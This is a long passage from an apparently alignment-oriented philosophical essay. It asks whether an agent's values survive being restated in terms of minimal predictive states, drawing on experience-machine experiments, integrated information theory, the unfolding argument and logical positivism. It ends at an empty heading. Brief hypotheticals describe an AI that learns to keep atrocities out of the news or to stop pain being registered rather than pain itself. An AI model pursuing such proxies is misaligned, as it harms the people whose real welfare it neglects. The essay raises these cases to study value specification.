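If different learners tended to develop the same representations, translation might work in practice even where the theorems give no guarantee. The belief-state experiments give some evidence that they do. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry appears in transformers and in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. We would expect this if good predictors of a process converge on its minimal state.

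There is evidence from larger systems too. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several image-recognition networks had developed similar detectors for edges and curves, though they did not know whether this would hold for more complex features. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers from 20 random starting points at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and found that wider networks were more alike in both their predictions and their representations.

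Their experiments with photographs, however, show that equally accurate models can organise the same data differently. Two training runs of the same image classifier had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The two models were not close in distribution, with a divergence of about 1.1, so they do not illustrate the theorem about close predictions. The classifiers represented ten categories in only two dimensions, which may have forced arbitrary choices that a larger representation would avoid.

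Even strong convergence may come from similar training data rather than from the structure of the world, since most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs and text that people produced. Such convergence would still be useful for translating between a person and a machine trained on human data. It would be less reassuring for an agent whose new model came from instruments that people had never used.

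Similarity scores also summarise a whole representation, while a utility function may depend on a small part of it. Two networks could have almost identical scores even if only one kept the bit V, because V improves prediction by just 0.0003 bits. Checking whether a particular goal would carry over requires testing for the distinctions it depends on.

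## Valued things that make no difference to what the observer will see

A distinction is predictively idle if it doesn't change any probability in the chosen prediction target. Whether a distant patient recovered is idle for an observer who only has the weather left to forecast, so a minimal state built for that observer drops it. Someone who values an idle distinction may be able to keep it by enlarging the target, but only if someone can detect the difference at some time.

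### Differences that other people can see

In 1994, the philosopher Shelly Kagan described a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Kagan then described a second life that feels exactly the same to the man, but in which everyone around him is deceiving him for personal gain. People usually prefer the first life, according to Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*

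A state that predicts only what the businessman will see treats the two lives as one, so it can't support a preference between them. If he could hire a detective who would report different things in the two lives, then the lives are different instrumental states, even if he never hires one. The same is true of an undiscovered affair, as long as letters or witnesses remain. If no investigation could reveal the difference, the target has to include other people's observations. His wife, for example, hears what she says about him when he is out.

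*The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in a country the person knows little about. The person would prefer the world without it, but the pictures look much the same, so the two worlds get similar ranks. If a few news photographs do show mass graves, the AI may learn only that the person wants killings kept out of the news. A state that predicts only the pictures merges the two worlds, while one that also predicts what the victims see keeps them apart. Including the victims' observations helps only if the new model contains those people too.

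### Differences that disappear at some moment

In his 2008 essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe stops any further signal from reaching us. He argued that we should still believe the ship exists, because the physical laws that explain what we see imply it.

Suppose the ship's engineer can install a reliable life-support system or a cheaper one that will fail after the ship has crossed this horizon. Apart from the cost, nobody on Earth will ever see a difference. An agent that ranks outcomes by a state built to predict only what people on Earth will observe will therefore choose the cheaper system. The donor's similar problem went away once it was possible to phone the hospital, but no answer from the ship can reach Earth. So the state has to predict the passengers' observations too, even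 though nobody on Earth can ever check those predictions.

An agent's own observations end when it dies, so a state that predicts only these does not distinguish between the things that might happen afterwards. Kosoy's bodyguard robot had the same problem. A novelist who wants her last book published after her death needs a target that includes what readers will see. Other wishes are harder to check. If a dying man asks a friend to burn his letters unread, only the friend will know whether she read them first, and after she dies there may be no evidence left.

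We can tell a painting from a perfect forgery as long as labels, receipts or memories show which is which. Once these records are all gone, everyone would make the same forecasts about both paintings, so adding more observers to the target doesn't help distinguish them. Retrodiction doesn't help either, so the target has to include the lost records.

Suppose a collector can keep one of the two paintings, and values the original at 100 and the forgery at 1. With the labels, the collector takes the original and gets 100. Without them, the collector has to guess and gets 50.5 on average, so the collector should pay up to 49.5 to save the labels from a fire. An agent that valued only how the paintings will look would pay nothing.

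### Differences that nobody can ever see

Suppose a machine takes in one ring and puts out two exact duplicates, by a process that treats both alike. (If someone could follow the first ring through the machine, its path would be a fact about the past, like the history of the painting.) A person's model may still label one of the duplicates "original". The label affects nobody's observations, past or future, so no target made of observations can distinguish the two ways of assigning it. A target that included the label would distinguish them, but both models would need to have the label already. The same is true of the happiness of ghosts, if ghosts affect nothing that anyone observes.

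| What someone values | Target that merges the two situations | Target that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Being loved, not deceived | The person's own observations | What an investigation would find, or what the family observes |
| The safety of strangers | The person's own observations | The strangers' observations |
| Passengers beyond the horizon | All observations on Earth | The passengers' observations |
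| Publication after one's death | The author's own observations | Readers' observations |
| Owning the original painting, with all records lost | Everyone's future observations | The past records |
| Owning the original of two exact duplicates | Everyone's observations at all times | Only the label "original" |

### The experience machine

Most of the evidence on whether people value such things comes from a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experience they want, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life and users forget having made it. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Users could do nothing inside the machine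 to find out that they are in a tank, although anyone standing next to it could see that they are.

Philosophers mostly side with Nozick. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 respondents rejected the machine or leaned that way, while 13% leaned towards entering. Their training may not make their answers more reliable. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* tested philosophers on several versions of the choice, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that they were only slightly more consistent than other people.

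In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), De Brigard reversed the choice. His participants imagined being told that they had been in a machine all their lives because of a mistake. They could return to reality or stay. In the wording that *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, anyone who stayed would forget the conversation. Some learned nothing about their real lives, while others learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison or were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

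In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) reused the Boris case but specified that he would be equally happy in either life.

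Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, went back to asking people about their own lives. The machine offered them "vastly more enjoyable and varied" experiences, including contact with simulated versions of the people they liked. A second version of the scenario added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Choice | Participants | Chose reality | Source |
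|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% | Weijers (2013) |
| Leave the machine, real life not described | About 24 students | 54% | de Brigard |
| Leave the machine for prison | 24 students | 13% | de Brigard |
| Leave the machine for Monaco | About 24 students | 50% | de Brigard |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 77 students | 45% | Weijers (2013) |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 people recruited online | 90% | Rowland |
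| Enter a more enjoyable machine | 140 people recruited online | 58% | Weijers (2019) |
| The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 people recruited online | 32% | Weijers (2019) |

De Brigard concluded that people may want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his figure of 13% as the effect of reversing the choice, but that figure comes from the prison version, so it also reflects how unpleasant prison would be. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that slightly more than half of participants chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. The groups were also very small. An even split among 24 people is compatible with a share of about 30% to 70% in the wider population.

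When De Brigard told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they had experienced, 59% wanted to stay in the machine, which gave his view more support. Basil Smith later ran a similar test on a broader sample from two countries and found that 71% wanted to stay, though Weijers notes that Smith put more emphasis on having to start life again.

In a 2019 talk, Weijers traces the low support for reality in the first Boris experiment to three changes from Nozick's version. Removing distractions from the wording raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality added another 12. Weijers intended the last two changes to reduce people's preference for the familiar, so that preference would account for about 24 of the 40 points.

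Boris was also much happier in that machine. Rowland points out that someone can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure, which would explain why far more people chose the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

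The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. But they had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality, so anyone even slightly unsure that pleasure is all that matters should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but possibly very little.

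Weijers's 2019 figures suggest that much of this weight comes from other people. Support for reality fell by 26 points when family and friends were no longer there. He takes this to show that reality is worth about half as much without them, but the figures measure how many participants preferred reality, not how much each one valued it. In the new wording, participants also read that everyone close to them had decided to enter the machine, which may have made it seem more attractive.

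### Whether these preferences are mistakes

Some philosophers accept an experience requirement on well-being, which says that something can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. On this view, the businessman's two lives are equally good for him. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an early study by Daniel Haybron in which participants disagreed with this view. They said that a deluded man whose life was going terribly was happy but lacked well-being.

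Later results are more favourable to the requirement. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) found that people's judgements depended far more on a person's state of mind than on outside conditions, even when the question was whether someone had a good life. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues explain in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* that participants in two of these studies rated a cheerful man before and after learning that his family and friends secretly despised him. The deception affected ratings of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than ratings of whether he was "happy". Outside conditions still had a sizeable effect.

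Even if the experience requirement is correct, it concerns only what is good for a person, and people also value other things. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that we prefer the real life because it contributes more to the world, which is a moral reason rather than one about our own well-being. This is a good defence of the view that only pleasure matters to well-being. But an agent that wants to contribute to the world must still distinguish real contributions from simulated ones, so a translation that merges them loses something the agent values.

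Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, is a more direct threat to the evidence. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% swapped it for the other. Piara, Lam and Feldman replicated the bias in three of four classic decision problems. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still uses it, along with risk aversion, to explain why people refuse the machine.

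The bias cannot easily explain Rowland's result, because Boris has to choose between two new lives and has spent equal time in the machine and in reality. Smith also questions whether people who want to keep the life they have are being irrational. They may value particular relationships, and may reasonably refuse to give those up for something new.

People might also dislike deception only because it usually leads to bad experiences later. Weijers notes that intuitions about imaginary cases draw on similar real ones, which include features that the thought experiment rules out. In real life, deceived people often find out. Suppose the businessman has a 0.2 chance of discovering the truth, and discovering it would lower his utility by 10 units. The deception then has an expected loss of 2 units, which falls to zero once discovery becomes impossible. If he dislikes deception only for this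 reason, he loses nothing when his minimal state drops information about it at that point.

Some evidence supports this explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study ignored part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Rowland's participants read that the machine would not malfunction and that Boris would be just as happy in it, and most of those who chose reality still said it mattered in itself. They may have invented these reasons afterwards, as Weijers warns of his own participants. But people can also start out preferring something as protection against being found out and come to value it for its own sake.

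People's views on the general principle are also unstable. Weijers has asked people whether an event can make their lives worse if they never experience any of its effects. They answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs. An agent learning a person's values from such answers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which question it asked.

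### How common such values are

All these experiments concern differences that someone else could see, and they suggest that most people value at least some of those differences. Depending on the wording, between 32% and 84% of participants would give up a more pleasant life in a machine to stay in reality. The lowest figure comes from the version in which their family and friends are no longer there, which suggests that people care more about real relationships than about reality as such. A target that included the other people's observations would capture those relationships.

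Wishes about what happens after death are also common, as wills and life insurance show. Survivors can usually see whether these wishes come true, so they too require only a target that covers more people. People much more rarely value a difference once all evidence of it is gone. Collectors pay more for original paintings than for good copies, but they identify originals from records, so one cannot infer from the prices what they would pay without records.

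The evidence that people value a difference is weakest when nobody can ever detect that difference. Someone might refuse to exchange a wedding ring for an exact duplicate, but that person would normally have seen which ring was the original. To test whether people value an undetectable difference, an experimenter would have to describe a case in which no record of the difference had ever existed, and the participants would have to believe it.

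## Conscious experience as a test case

Utilitarians in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham hold that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter. Many people who also value other things still think that a being matters morally only if it can feel. Nobody observes another being's experience directly, so a utility function based on either view depends on a latent variable, which people infer from reports, behaviour and brain activity. Under some theories of consciousness, that variable could change while every report and action stayed the same.

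Suppose an observer can send a system any inputs and see its outputs, but cannot look inside. If the observer's inputs count as actions, the minimal state is the causal state of the system's channel. Two systems that respond identically to every sequence of inputs are in the same causal state, however different they are inside. A utility function that depends only on this state therefore values them equally, even if one is in pain and the other feels nothing.

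### Two tollbooths with the same behaviour

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed two simple circuits that fit this description. Each controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters and then starts again. The circuit has to store how many quarters it has received, from zero to seven, which takes exactly three bits. The circuits differ in which bit pattern represents each number.

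| Quarters received | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The circuit without feedback counts in ordinary binary, with the digits in reverse order. Its first bit flips with every quarter, its second flips only when the first is 1, and its third flips only when the first two are both 1. Later bits never affect earlier ones, so the circuit is feed-forward.

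In the other circuit, the first and third bits affect each other. In the next quarter, the first bit changes to 1 if the state is 010 but stays at 0 if the state is 011, so it depends on the third bit. The third bit changes to 1 if the state is 010 but stays at 0 if the state is 110, so it depends on the first.

Hanson and Walker chose the patterns for the circuit with feedback at random. To find the feed-forward patterns, they first divided the numbers into even and odd. Every quarter turns an even number into an odd one or the reverse, so one bit can track this without the others. They then split the groups into the pairs 0 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. A quarter always moves both members of a pair into the same new pair, so the first two bits are enough to track the pair, and the third bit tells its members apart.

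Removing a machine's feedback can require more memory. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) point out that some eight-state machines need feedback if they have only three bits of memory. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, from the 1960s, guarantees a feed-forward equivalent for every finite machine, but the equivalent may be much larger. The tollbooths use the same amount of memory, so a difference in memory can't explain any difference in experience between them.

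### The amounts of consciousness

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, assigns the two circuits different amounts of consciousness. Its proponents start from features they find in every experience and look for matching physical properties. One feature is unity. For example, a person sees the left and right halves of a scene as a single scene. The matching property is that any division of the system into parts would change its causes and effects.

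To measure this, one divides the system in two, cuts the influence of one part on the other, and calculates how much the probabilities of the system's causes and effects change. The score is the change produced by the division that makes the least difference. In the feed-forward circuit, the third bit has no influence on the first two, so cutting the connection in that direction changes nothing. Φ (phi), the theory's overall measure, is therefore zero in every state of that circuit. Hanson and Walker calculated that it is above zero in every state of the circuit with feedback.

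*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a later statement of the theory by its proponents, accepts this kind of result and gives a similar example. Three circuits that count eight coins all pass through the same cycle of eight overall states. Two are equally hard to divide, but their parts affect one another in different ways, so one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third is not conscious as a whole, because it splits into two smaller systems that each have a low Φ.

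Suppose someone's utility equals Φ, and a fair coin has decided which of the first two circuits to install. Anyone who looks inside the circuit can tell whether the utility is 21.01 or 3.64. A state that contains only the information needed to predict the barrier doesn't distinguish the two circuits, so the utility estimated from it is their average, about 12.3, whichever one was installed.

An observer who can tamper with the bits needs a more detailed state. Suppose Hanson and Walker's tollbooths have each received two quarters, so both contain the pattern 010. The observer then changes the third bit to 1. In the circuit with feedback, 011 means five quarters, so the barrier lifts after three more. In the feed-forward circuit, it means six, so the barrier lifts after two more. The two circuits are now in different causal states, and a utility function that depends on Φ can assign them different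 values.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object to all theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. Besides integrated information theory, their main target is recurrent processing theory, which holds that people see a stimulus consciously only when later stages of visual processing feed back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

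1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which rest on people's reports of their experience.
2. Any system with feedback has a feed-forward counterpart with the same outputs for the same inputs. (Both kinds of neural network can approximate any such function as closely as one likes.)
3. No experiment can distinguish the two systems, except by measuring their internal workings.
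4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because the physical basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

Two robots built in these two ways would give the same reports in every experiment, including those with electrodes or magnetic pulses, which Doerig and colleagues count as further inputs. If the feed-forward robot is conscious, the theories are false. If their supporters insist that it is not, their only reason is the theory itself. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science".

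They acknowledge that the feed-forward counterpart often needs many more neurons. Evolution favours compact brains, so an animal's complex behaviour may be good evidence that its brain uses feedback. An observer could therefore infer something about an animal's causal structure from its behaviour alone. The inference would be much weaker for machines, because their designers can choose either structure.

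### Substitutions in general

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the argument to nearly all theories of consciousness. In their model of an experiment, a theory uses internal data i, such as a brain scan, to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(i). The experimenter uses a report r, such as a button press, to infer one experience, inf(r). The data contradict the theory if:

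inf(r) ∉ pred(i)

A substitution replaces the system with another that gives the same report but has different internal data i′, where pred(i) and pred(i′) have no experience in common. The experimenter infers the same experience for both systems, which can belong to at most one of the two sets. The theory's prediction therefore contradicts the inference for at least one system.

Kleiner and Hoel assume that any internal data can occur with any report, and that every prediction a theory of consciousness makes is incompatible with another of its predictions. A substitution then exists for every report, so either all the experimenter's inferences are wrong or the theory is false. The proof does not rely specifically on feedback. One could replace a brain with any universal computer that produced the same reports, or even with a system based on AIXI.

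A theory can avoid substitutions by tying its predictions to reports. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that if reports completely determine the internal data a theory uses, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. They apply this result to behaviourism and, more tentatively, to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

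These two theorems cover opposite extremes. In real brains, reports constrain the internal data without determining them, so a theory can be tested and might pass. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) calls this middle ground "lenient dependency" and argues that it is much larger for humans than for language models. Known methods can turn a language model into a very different system with the same outputs, and the paper treats some of these substitutes as clearly not conscious. Humans are much further from any such substitute, so more of their properties could explain why they are conscious. The paper concludes that language models are not conscious and that consciousness requires continual learning. However, someone who thinks consciousness depends on internal organisation could agree that the substitutes are not conscious without concluding anything about the language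 model.

In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) proves that a broad class of functionalist theories have no substitutions. Functionalists hold that a mental state such as pain depends on what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. If a replacement does the same things, these theories therefore predict that it has the same experience.

### Replies from defenders

Defenders of integrated information theory mostly reject the idea that behaviour is the only legitimate evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science that goes "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". According to SelfAwarePatterns' summary in *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think it is fair to use knowledge of a human's internal structure when comparing the human with a black box.

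Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, argue that the unfolding argument rules out too many theories. They discuss Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary robot, which acts like a person by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Functionalists generally accept that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, so Blockhead could lack intelligence without its behaviour ever revealing it. If a theory is unscientific when it relies on differences that behaviour can't reveal, then theories about mental algorithms are unscientific too, along with theories about causal structure. This is a good objection to the unfolding argument, but it gives no reason to think that Φ measures consciousness.

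Usher and colleagues propose testing theories on humans first, using neural, behavioural and first-person evidence together. Kleiner and Hoel had already objected to restricting inferences to humans, because an animal's apparent pain could then never count against a theory implying that the animal felt nothing. Magnetic stimulation might also allow substitutions within a single human brain, by changing the internal data without changing the person's report.

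Doerig's group replied to its critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022). They argue that if experience can vary while everything measurable stays the same, it has no effects, and people cannot trust reports of even their own experience. But integrated information theory starts from such reports. A defender could answer that the causal structure of a person's brain does produce that person's reports, even though another structure could have produced the same ones. This answers the charge that experience has no effects, but it does not explain how people can know that their experience is unified, since their feed-forward counterparts would claim the same thing and be wrong.

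The dispute continued in 2025. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* with many signatories, argued that integrated information theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. That April, the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment with 256 participants that contradicted some predictions of both integrated information theory and global workspace theory. The two publications are compatible, because a theory can make testable predictions about human brains and also make claims about feed-forward machines that no experiment on humans could check. In the 2021 journal version of the tollbooth paper, Hanson and Walker allow that a theory need not be falsifiable to be scientific, but they still object that Φ makes no observable difference beyond a machine's internal representations.

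### What each view requires for translation

Someone can value a thing that no behavioural test detects. But translating that value requires the old and new models to share observables that determine it, and each theory of consciousness implies a different set of observables.

| View | Example of a pair with different experiences | What the state must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism about behaviour | None with identical behaviour | Responses to every input |
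| Functionalism about inner organisation | A person and Blockhead | Internal states and how each leads to the next |
| Integrated information theory | The two tollbooths | How each part responds to interventions on the others |
| Dualism with zombies | A person and an exact physical duplicate | No set of physical observables is enough |

Functionalism about behaviour fits minimal predictive states best, because the state already contains everything the utility function depends on. Functionalism about inner organisation fits less well. If Blockhead responds to every input exactly as a person would, merging the internal states that respond identically reduces both to the same minimal machine. This removes the difference in inner organisation that, on this view, might make the person conscious and Blockhead not.

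Researchers also dispute how much inner organisation a functionalist needs to preserve. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes computational functionalism, the view that experience arises from computation in any medium. On this view, the tollbooths have the same experience, if any, because they perform the same computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) places integrated information theory at a finer level. That theory also allows consciousness in silicon but requires a particular causal structure. Many causal structures can implement the same algorithm, just as many algorithms can produce the same behaviour.

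A well-known argument for functionalism does not decide between these levels. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as a challenge to non-physicalist views such as its own. Suppose surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Such a small change presumably leaves the person's experience as it was. If the surgeons replace every neuron this way, the resulting silicon brain should be conscious too. But the person would report no change at any step even if experience were slowly fading, so the reports cannot support the assumption that it stays the same. A defender of integrated information theory could also accept the conclusion if the chips affected one another exactly as the neurons had.

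An agent unsure which theory of consciousness is right can use the most detailed target. Suppose it assigns probability 0.4 to functionalism about behaviour and 0.6 to integrated information theory, and relieving real pain is worth 1. Relieving apparent pain is then worth 1 in a robot with feedback, which both theories count as conscious, and 0.4 in its feed-forward counterpart, which only functionalism counts as conscious. A state that predicts the responses of every internal part distinguishes the two robots, so the utility function passes the factoring test. However, such a state is close to a complete physical description, and an agent with limited memory that only had to forecast behaviour would have no reason to keep it.

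Recording neural activity may also not be enough. *IIT 4.0* describes a network of five units with a Φ of 10.79. Switching one unit off raises Φ slightly, but fixing that unit in the off state lowers Φ to 3.31. The unit is off in both cases, so if nothing would have switched it on anyway, the records of the network's activity could be identical. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by trying to switch the unit on. A target for integrated information theory therefore has to include interventions on the parts, even ones nobody carries out.

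### Zombies

Hanson and Walker call their feed-forward machines zombies because the machines reproduce the behaviour of one that the theory counts as conscious. Philosophers usually use the word for a being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers argued that such a being is possible, though not in a world with our natural laws, and that experience is therefore something beyond the physical facts. Most physicalists deny that such a being is possible.

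Adding neural activity to the prediction target distinguishes the tollbooths, but it doesn't distinguish a person from a zombie, because every scan and every intervention gives the same result for both. A target that included experience would distinguish them, but the new model would need a variable for experience that the agent could match with the one in the old model.

The factoring test does not reveal this problem. Suppose an agent's old model gives every apparent person a 0.9 chance of being conscious, and no observation can change that. Relieving someone's apparent pain adds 1 to utility if the person is conscious and subtracts 0.3 either way, so the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The chance is the same after every history, so expected utility depends only on the physical state, and the utility function passes the test. But a new model with no variable for experience does not include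 the 0.9, though the agent could carry it over from the old model. Another agent with the same data might start from 0.1, expect a loss of 0.2 and refuse to help, and no observation could settle which agent was right.

Chalmers's own view leaves a similar ambiguity. If laws of nature connect physical states to experiences, no zombies exist, and experience is a function of the physical state. But different candidate laws would fit all the physical data equally well. Feed-forward machines might feel nothing under one law and feel what their counterparts with feedback feel under another, so a utility function about experience would translate differently under each.

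### Experience as a natural latent

Natural latents might offer a way to translate a goal about experience without first choosing a theory of consciousness. Suppose someone's pain lasts long enough for nine reports and nine brain scans, each correct with probability 0.9 and with independent errors. The mathematics is the same as in the earlier case of the distant patient with two batches of nine messages. Any latent variable that accounts for the agreement between the reports and the scans must determine whether the person is in pain to within about 0.01 bits. Two models of the person would then almost certainly agree on whether the person is in pain, even if one described the brain in psychological terms and the other in terms of cells.

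The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent, since reports and scans may both depend on a neural process that makes information available for speech and action. Kleiner and Hoel mention Block's distinction between this kind of access and experience itself, which he calls phenomenal consciousness. If one can occur without the other, the natural latent is the information that the person can access, just as it was the clerk's note rather than the patient's recovery when every message was copied from the note. An agent that translated its utility function through this latent could try to stop people from registering pain instead of stopping the pain.

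Kleiner and Hoel use a comparison with temperature to explain why more measurements might not help. A scientist can measure the motion of a gas's molecules and separately measure its temperature with a thermometer. In experiments on consciousness, they argue, the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the report, so neither gives independent access to experience. If experience is itself a physical process, though, this objection is much weaker, because the measurements may be detecting that process.

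The wiring of a tollbooth cannot be part of a natural latent between its behaviour and its internal parts. Suppose a fair coin decides which of Hanson and Walker's circuits to install. One observable is the outward record of quarters and barrier movements, and the other is what someone sees on opening the case. Both show how many quarters the tollbooth has received since the barrier last lifted, and they are independent given that number, so the number is an exact natural latent. Opening the case also shows the wiring, but the outward record gives no information about it. The natural latent therefore omits the wiring, which determines whether Φ is zero. Similarly, if experience as dualists conceive it can vary freely while the physical facts stay fixed, it is like the unrelated coin flip added to the shared bits of the two strings, and it need not have a counterpart in another model.

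Beings that cannot report their experience raise a different difficulty. In some experiments, researchers establish that certain eye movements track what people say they see, then use the eye movements in place of reports. This extends the method to people who remain silent, but it assumes that they resemble the people who gave reports. No octopus has given a verbal report, and an octopus's nervous system is very different from a human's. Two recordings of an octopus's brain activity might share a lot of information, such as how alert it is and what it is about to do. The theorems guarantee that any exact natural latent between the recordings has a counterpart in a better model, but they do not identify which part of the shared information, if any, is the octopus's pain.

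## Whether values can refer only to what has predictive consequences

An agent that restates its utility function in terms of a minimal predictive state gives up its preferences between situations that the state merges. Someone could defend this by arguing that if no possible observation separates two situations, a preference between them isn't about anything. The defence could rest on the claim that a sentence asserting one situation rather than the other has no content. It could instead rest on the claim that the sentence has content but nobody has a good reason to care whether it is true, or on the claim that no agent can learn to bring about one situation rather than the other.

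If the claim about meaning were true, the other two would follow, because there would be nothing to care about or learn. The agent would lose nothing when its state merged the situations. The claim about learning is much weaker, and it is the only one that Kosoy's mathematics supports.

### The verification principle

The claim about meaning comes from logical positivism, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s centred on a group of philosophers in Vienna. Its verification principle, as *Logical Positivism* summarises it, is that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be verified by experience. Rudolf Carnap used the principle to reject metaphysics but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, still thought that metaphysical statements could express an attitude towards life. On that view, someone who calls one of two identical rings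 "the original" may be expressing an attachment without stating a fact.

A. J. Ayer, whose *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936) brought these ideas to English readers, had trouble stating the principle precisely. His first version required that a statement, combined with other premises, imply some observation that those premises do not imply alone. Any statement can meet this requirement. For example, "a ghost is happy" and the premise "if a ghost is happy, it is raining" together imply that it is raining, which the premise alone does not.

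For the second edition, Ayer required the extra premises to be true by definition or verifiable in their own right. In 1949, the logician Alonzo Church found a way round this too. Applied to ghosts, his method uses a premise such as:

Either it is dry and windy, or it is cold and no ghost is happy.

If it is raining, the first half of the premise is false, so it must be cold. The premise therefore helps to imply an observation and passes Ayer's test. If a ghost is happy, the second half is false, so it must be windy. The statement "a ghost is happy" therefore also helps to imply an observation, so it counts as meaningful.

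A defender of minimal predictive states can avoid this trouble by using probabilities. A fixed model already determines how ghosts and rain are related, so nobody can make a distinction matter for prediction by inventing a premise that connects them. But whether a distinction matters depends on the model and on what is being predicted, and an agent that is changing its model needs a reason to trust the new model about which distinctions don't matter.

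Critics also apply the principle to itself. The New World Encyclopedia points out that it is not true by definition and no observation confirms it, so it is meaningless by its own standard. In *Meaning and verification*, Moritz Schlick replies that the principle is "no theory at all", only a description of how people give sentences their meaning. His model is Einstein, who explained what it means for two distant events to be simultaneous by describing how to measure it.

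This answers the charge of self-refutation, but a description of practice has to be accurate. People ordinarily distinguish what a statement means from the evidence for it, as did Ayer. He held that blood on Jack's jacket may be evidence that Jack is the murderer but is not part of what the accusation means. Likewise, a favourable message may be evidence that the distant patient has recovered, but it is not part of what it means to say so.

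### Which observations count as possible

Schlick counted a statement as meaningful if someone could describe an observation that would verify it. Nobody had seen the far side of the moon when he wrote, but he argued that statements about it would be meaningful even if the laws of nature ruled out going there, because we can say what a person there would see or touch. He also considered survival after death an ordinary empirical hypothesis, since following the instruction "Wait until you die!" could test it.

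Schlick's principle is broad enough to distinguish most of the situations that minimal states merge. In the patient's case, we can easily describe what someone at the bedside would see. So even if Schlick was right about meaning, his principle doesn't support a prediction target that covers only one agent's future observations.

*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a LessWrong essay, defends a stricter rule that fits the method better: a claim that something exists is meaningless unless it changes what the believer expects to experience. The rule applies only to claims about what exists, so it does not make itself meaningless. When a reader asked about someone who rolls a six and then loses all memory of it, the author accepted that "I rolled a six" becomes meaningless because it no longer affects any prediction. Causal states likewise drop facts about the past that do not affect predictions.

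The author admits that the rule makes altruism hard to explain. If it is meaningless to say that other people exist, it is unclear how anyone could do them good. The author suspects that "it all adds up to normality", since people can still appear in the map one uses for prediction. That may be enough for an agent that never changes its map. But if a new map predicts equally well and leaves the patient out, the agent has no reason under the rule to think either map is more correct, and so no reason to preserve its concern for the patient.

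### What an agent cannot learn

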